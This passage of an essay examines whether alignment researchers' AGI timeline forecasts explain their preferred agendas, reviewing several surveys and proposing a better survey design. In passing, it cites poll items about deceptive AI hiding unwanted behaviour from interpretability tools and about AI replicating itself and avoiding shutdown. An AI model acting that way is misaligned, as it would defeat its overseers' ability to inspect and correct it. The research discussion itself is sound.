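| AGI likely later | Nanda and colleagues, who say tight feedback would still matter if AGI were 20 years away | Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wants more work that pays off if AGI takes longer than ten years |

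Hobbhahn and Benson-Tilsen both favor the agendas that the claim about timelines would predict, and both cite timelines as a reason. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue with Demski, Benson-Tilsen says that people trying to prevent extinction put too much of their effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. He therefore wants to show that AGI is not extremely likely to come that soon. He could still want plenty of near-term work, since his point is about the balance of the whole field.

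Demski largely agrees with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI surpasses people within a few years, but he works in one of the slowest fields in alignment. These positions are consistent if, for example, he expects AI to finish the theory, or thinks that quicker methods would fail and only slow research has a chance.

Nanda and colleagues are in the cell for long timelines and near-term work only because they say they would favor such work if they expected long timelines, which they don't. Many people who improve today's models probably expect AGI to take decades, but they have little reason to cite a date to justify their work. Gao and Ngo are missing from the table because neither gave a date in these exchanges. Amodei would be hard to place because in 2025 he wanted both a detector by 2027 and a complete diagnostic scan that might take until 2035. Single examples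 can show that a combination is possible, but not how common it is.

### What else divides researchers

Researchers disagree about how soon they should be able to tell that a project is on the right track. Nanda and colleagues aim to know within two weeks whether a research direction is working. Lindsey's practice in 2025 was looser, though his team did work that Nanda and colleagues admire. He found objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not very helpful for finding one. In one project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent it. Nanda and colleagues think his team could work this way because of its unusual judgment and its early access to new models.

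Their dispute with Gao is partly factual. He thinks that measuring how faithfully an explanation reproduces a network's behavior gives good feedback. They spent a year improving a similar measure for sparse autoencoders and found that it was little guide to practical use. Researchers could settle this by checking whether explanations that score better on Gao's measures also do better at tasks such as finding a hidden goal. The result would be informative whether AGI is three or thirty years away.

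How hard researchers expect alignment to be matters at least as much as their timelines. In November 2025 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that most current language models are pretty well aligned, and that he would probably choose Claude 3 Opus's considered values over those of a typical person. But he remained very worried about future models. His post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) uses a graph by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah that shows how people can spread their probability differently across levels of difficulty. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how reassuring it is that current AI systems mostly seem nice.

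A variation on the lead-time model shows when difficulty outweighs the date. Suppose monitoring tools help only if alignment is easy, a theory of agency helps only if it is hard, and each is equally valuable in the case where it helps. Theory is the better choice when

P(hard) × P(time for theory) > P(easy) × P(time for monitoring)

On the short forecast, the chance that AI has not arrived is 90% after one year and 10% after twelve, so theory is the better choice only for someone more than 90% sure that alignment is hard. On the long forecast, the chances are 99% and 55%, and the threshold falls to about 64%. Someone who is 80% sure should therefore choose monitoring on the short forecast and theory on the long one. Someone who is 95% sure should choose theory on either forecast, and someone who is 50% sure should choose monitoring on either. Some researchers hold each of these last two views,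 and learning the arrival date would not change what they do.

Expectations about whether AGI will resemble today's models are harder to separate from expectations about when it will arrive. Nanda and colleagues expect the first truly dangerous systems to look similar to current language models if timelines are short. They accept that people who expect something wildly different would be less excited about their work, but say the same is true of nearly all empirical safety research. For those people, they suggest topics that have stayed relevant across several architectures, such as superposition. Gao expects AGI to look very different but doesn't say when it will come. If he and Nanda's team agreed on a date, part of this disagreement might disappear, because a later date leaves more time for a new design to appear. Steven Byrnes would expect a new design even if AGI came in five years.

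Researchers with the same forecast also favor different agendas because they trust AI labor to different degrees, though that trust is easier to justify in interpretability than in agent foundations. Cammarata wants AI agents to run large numbers of experiments on neurons, and Tigges and colleagues already use them to describe what neurons do. People can check a description by using it to predict when the neuron will be active and comparing the prediction with the real network. A plausible but invented description would usually fail this check. Agent foundations has no comparable test for a definition of agency. A researcher who expects AI soon and thinks it will do most of the next decade's interpretability work could therefore agree with Gao that full understanding is worth pursuing. Another researcher with the same forecast might doubt that the agents' explanations would add up to an understanding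 people could use, and would then side with Nanda's team.

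## Surveys of researchers' forecasts and priorities

The most direct way to measure how much timelines matter is to ask the same researchers for a forecast and for ratings of several agendas, then see how common each combination is. Since 2024, at least five surveys or sets of interviews have asked researchers about alignment or AI risk. None reports how forecasts relate to ratings of particular alignment agendas, though they do contain some indirect evidence.

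### The survey that came closest

In early 2024 AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all of them through LessWrong posts and donated $40 to an AI safety organization for each eligible respondent. Respondents rated how promising they found several groups of agendas and how strongly they agreed that AGI would exist within five years. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, they were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, followed by methods for controlling models, such as removing deception. They were less excited about getting AI to solve alignment, and least excited about theory, which included corrigibility and provably safe designs.

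Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, although they wrongly believed that most of their colleagues did. Attributing the field's enthusiasm for evaluations to very short timelines would therefore misjudge many researchers' timelines. In the lead-time model, a one-in-six chance that theory finishes in time is enough to rank it ahead of monitoring, and many people who don't expect AGI within five years would presumably put the chance higher. If they still rated theory last, they probably expected less from it than the model assumes.

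In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) suspect that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is more tangible, measurable and prestigious in the short term. All three work at AE Studio, which favors approaches that would mostly count as theory, so they have a stake in this explanation.

AE Studio also measured how strongly respondents preferred a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later. Those who discounted the future more were slightly more supportive of theory (r = 0.19, p = 0.03). AE Studio suggests that they may feel less urgency about alignment and so be more willing to accept work that is less practical. But the opposite result would have been just as easy to predict, since theory takes longer to produce results. The correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation in support for theory, and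 it could easily be due to chance because the study was exploratory and ran many comparisons. Impatience about money is also a poor proxy for beliefs about when AI will arrive.

AE Studio published the anonymized answers, so anyone could check whether people who expected AGI within five years rated theory lower. With 125 respondents, a correlation would have to be about 0.18 or stronger to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Part of any relationship would also be lost because of the question's wording, since people expecting AGI in 2032 and in 2100 would both disagree that it was less than five years away.

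One commenter, who had abandoned the survey because it was long and demanding, thought the respondents were probably more junior than the label "alignment researcher" suggests. AE Studio replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. A commenter from the training program MATS reported that its applicants and mentors also preferred understanding existing models to theory. This preference is therefore probably not specific to AE Studio's sample, though both samples may miss the most senior researchers.

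### Priorities without forecasts

The most detailed ratings of agendas come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Expert Survey* (2025). O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 rated only areas they knew well from a list of 105. They scored each area's importance and tractability from 1 to 5. Importance was how far they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability was whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" is the product of its two average scores. The table gives seven of the 76 areas that received enough ratings.

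| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 13 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 32 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 53 |
| Formal verification | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 54 |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 59 |
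| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 60 |

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a two-year window puts slow research at a disadvantage, but this can't be the main reason theory ranked low. The importance question has no time limit, and on importance alone decision theory would rank 51st instead of 53rd, and embedded agency, a branch of agent foundations, 58th instead of 59th. Respondents seem to have thought that theory would achieve less even if it succeeded. However, people who value theory mainly for superhuman AI couldn't show it, because preventing 100 deaths and preventing extinction both count as reducing severe harm. Respondents also couldn't use a five-point scale to show that they thought one agenda was worth ten times as much as another.

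The interpretability ratings resemble the dispute between Nanda's team and Gao. Validating and applying interpretability methods was among the five areas on which respondents agreed most. Feature and circuit analysis, which is closer to fully reverse-engineering a network, drew the second-most disagreement of any area. Only six to eight people rated each of these two areas, and they were probably mostly the same people. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents about their occupation, expertise, experience and employer but not when they expected AGI, so their answers can't be used to check whether those who thought little of circuit analysis expected AGI sooner.

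### Beliefs without agendas

Other surveys cover beliefs about AI but don't ask people to rate agendas. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, mostly from academics who publish on machine learning. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. He found that 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Academics' agreement with this statement averaged 3.18 on a five-point scale, and safety researchers' averaged 1.86. Field also asked when people should build AGI, but the answers are preferences rather than forecasts.

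Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample. All nine of their average scores are multiples of one-seventh, so the scores probably come from seven people. That is too few to show how forecasts relate to agendas, and Field did not ask about agendas.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers from leading labs and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more skeptical than lab researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The interviews were about how AI will develop, so they don't show which alignment agendas either group prefers.

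In July 2026 CaML, a group studying alignment and the possible suffering of AI systems, polled a panel of 15 alignment researchers and then opened the polls to the public. The statements included that deceptive AI will be able to hide unwanted behavior from interpretability tools, and that understanding how language models learn is underrated compared with instilling specific behaviors. CaML told respondents to read most claims about the future as referring to roughly the next two years. This makes their answers easier to compare, but it means the polls don't measure how respondents' timelines differ. In CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*, a panel of 14 researchers answered on an 11-point scale, which records more detail than a five-point one but doesn't make up for the small panel.

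### Measuring how much a question explains

The Forecasting Research Institute has a method for estimating how much of a disagreement one question accounts for, but it applied the method to AI risk, not alignment agendas. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the worried group began with a median 25% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, while the skeptics' median was 0.1%. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The median forecasts were then 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the skeptics.

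Participants looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might change their minds. For each one, they estimated the probability of a yes and the risk of catastrophe given a yes or a no. Two people's estimates are enough to calculate how far apart they should expect to be once they know the answer:

expected gap = P(yes) × gap after a yes + P(no) × gap after a no

Suppose a worried person thinks there is an 80% chance that testers find dangerous abilities in AI by 2030. They put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if testers do and 5% if they don't, for an overall risk of 25%. A skeptic thinks there is a 20% chance of the finding and puts the risk at 3% with it and 0.5% without it, for an overall risk of 1%. Their estimates are 24 points apart. The gap would grow to 27 points if testers found dangerous abilities and shrink to 4.5 if they didn't. If the chance of the finding is 50%,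 halfway between their estimates, the expected gap is 15.75 points. Whether testers find dangerous abilities by 2030 therefore accounts for about a third of their disagreement.

If the skeptic also gave the finding an 80% chance, the skeptic's overall risk estimate would be 2.5% and the present gap would be 22.5 points. The expected gap after learning the answer would also be 22.5 points (0.8 × 27 + 0.2 × 4.5), so the question would account for none of the disagreement. Similarly, learning when AI will arrive can be expected to bring two researchers closer on agendas only if they disagree about the date and the date affects which agendas at least one of them favors.

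One of the best questions in Rosenberg and colleagues' study was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They estimated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical skeptic by only about 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

The difference between the two groups' timelines also depended on the threshold used. Both groups gave a chance of about 90% that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the medians were 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the skeptics. The first question alone would have suggested that timelines explained none of the groups' disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's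 *adversarial-collab* repository contains the participants' conditional forecasts and the code, so researchers could adapt the method to study alignment agendas.

### What a correlation would leave open

Researchers' views of current AI could shape both their forecasts and their choice of agenda, producing a strong correlation between the two even if forecasts had no effect on agendas. Suppose half of 100 researchers think today's language models will lead to transformative AI. Of these, 80% expect it within ten years (a short forecast) and 80% prefer empirical work. In the other half, both figures are 20%. Suppose also that within each half, people with short and long forecasts are equally likely to prefer empirical work. In the whole group, 68% of those with short forecasts would prefer empirical work, compared with 32% of those with long ones.

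Field's survey averages suggest that researchers' actual beliefs are linked in this way. The safety researchers he surveyed were much less likely than academics to think AGI too distant to worry about, and much more likely to think that existing methods could produce it (averages of 3.57 and 2.40). Workplaces could have a similar effect. Someone who joins a leading lab may come to expect faster progress because of what they see there, and may take up empirical work because the lab has models to make safe.

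Surveyors can ask about these background beliefs and compare people who share them, but they can't easily identify people who adopted a forecast because it suits their work, since those people would give the same answers as people whose forecast came first. People may also take both their forecasts and their research preferences from colleagues. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thought trust in peers' reasoning was a more likely explanation for this than a desire to conform.

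### A survey with fixed arrival dates

A better survey would ask each person how they would rank the research agendas if their forecast were different. Respondents would first give a probability distribution for when AI will reach a precisely defined threshold, and rank the agendas under that forecast. They would then rank the agendas again, supposing that AI reaches the threshold in exactly 3, 10 and 30 years. Any disagreement that remains when everyone supposes the same date can't come from different forecasts.

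In the invented example below, Lena thinks only theory would work on superhuman AI, and Ravi thinks theory does not apply to neural networks. The rankings list the best agenda first, with M for monitoring, I for interpretability and T for theory.

| Researcher | Expects AI in | Own forecast | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 3 years | M, I, T | M, I, T | I, M, T | T, I, M |
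| Tomas | 20 years | T, I, M | M, I, T | I, M, T | T, I, M |
| Lena | 5 years | T, I, M | T, I, M | T, I, M | T, I, M |
| Ravi | 20 years | I, M, T | M, I, T | I, M, T | I, M, T |
| Total disagreement | | 11 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

To measure the disagreement between two people, count the pairs of agendas that they put in opposite orders. Ines and Tomas disagree about all three pairs under their own forecasts, while Ines and Ravi disagree only about monitoring and interpretability. Adding up all six pairings of the four researchers gives 11. When they all suppose the same date, the total falls to 9, 6 or 6, which averages 7. The share of disagreement that disappears is

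(11 − 7) ÷ 11 ≈ 36%

The figure is 18% if researchers assume AI arrives in 3 years and 45% if they assume 10 or 30. Assuming the same arrival date can also create disagreement. Tomas and Lena agree completely under their own forecasts, but they would disagree about everything if both assumed AI arrives in three years.

The result depends heavily on who takes part. All of the disagreement would disappear in a sample of only Ines and Tomas, and none of it would in a sample of only Lena and Ravi. A survey recruited mostly from one forum could therefore give a misleading figure, so organizers would need to seek out theorists and researchers inside the labs. Paying respondents and keeping the survey short would help raise participation, since only about one in ten of the people invited to the surveys by Field and by O'Brien and colleagues took part.

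A survey that asks researchers to rank agendas under a supposed arrival date for AI must also specify what else they should suppose. Learning that AI will arrive in three years is evidence that it will resemble today's models. The survey could ask half of the respondents to suppose they have learned the date, and the other half to suppose that the date changes but the kind of AI they expect stays the same. If the first group's rankings shift more, part of the effect of timelines comes through beliefs about what AI will be like.

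People who have just ranked theory first may also be reluctant to rank it last. To test for this, the organizers could show some randomly chosen respondents a single hypothetical date before asking for their own forecast. Some respondents should also rank the agendas under their own forecast again a few weeks later, to show how much rankings vary when nothing has changed.

People aren't always good at predicting their own choices, so the organizers should survey the same researchers again a year later. Some forecasts will have changed by then, and the organizers could compare how each person's research changed with how that person had predicted it would.
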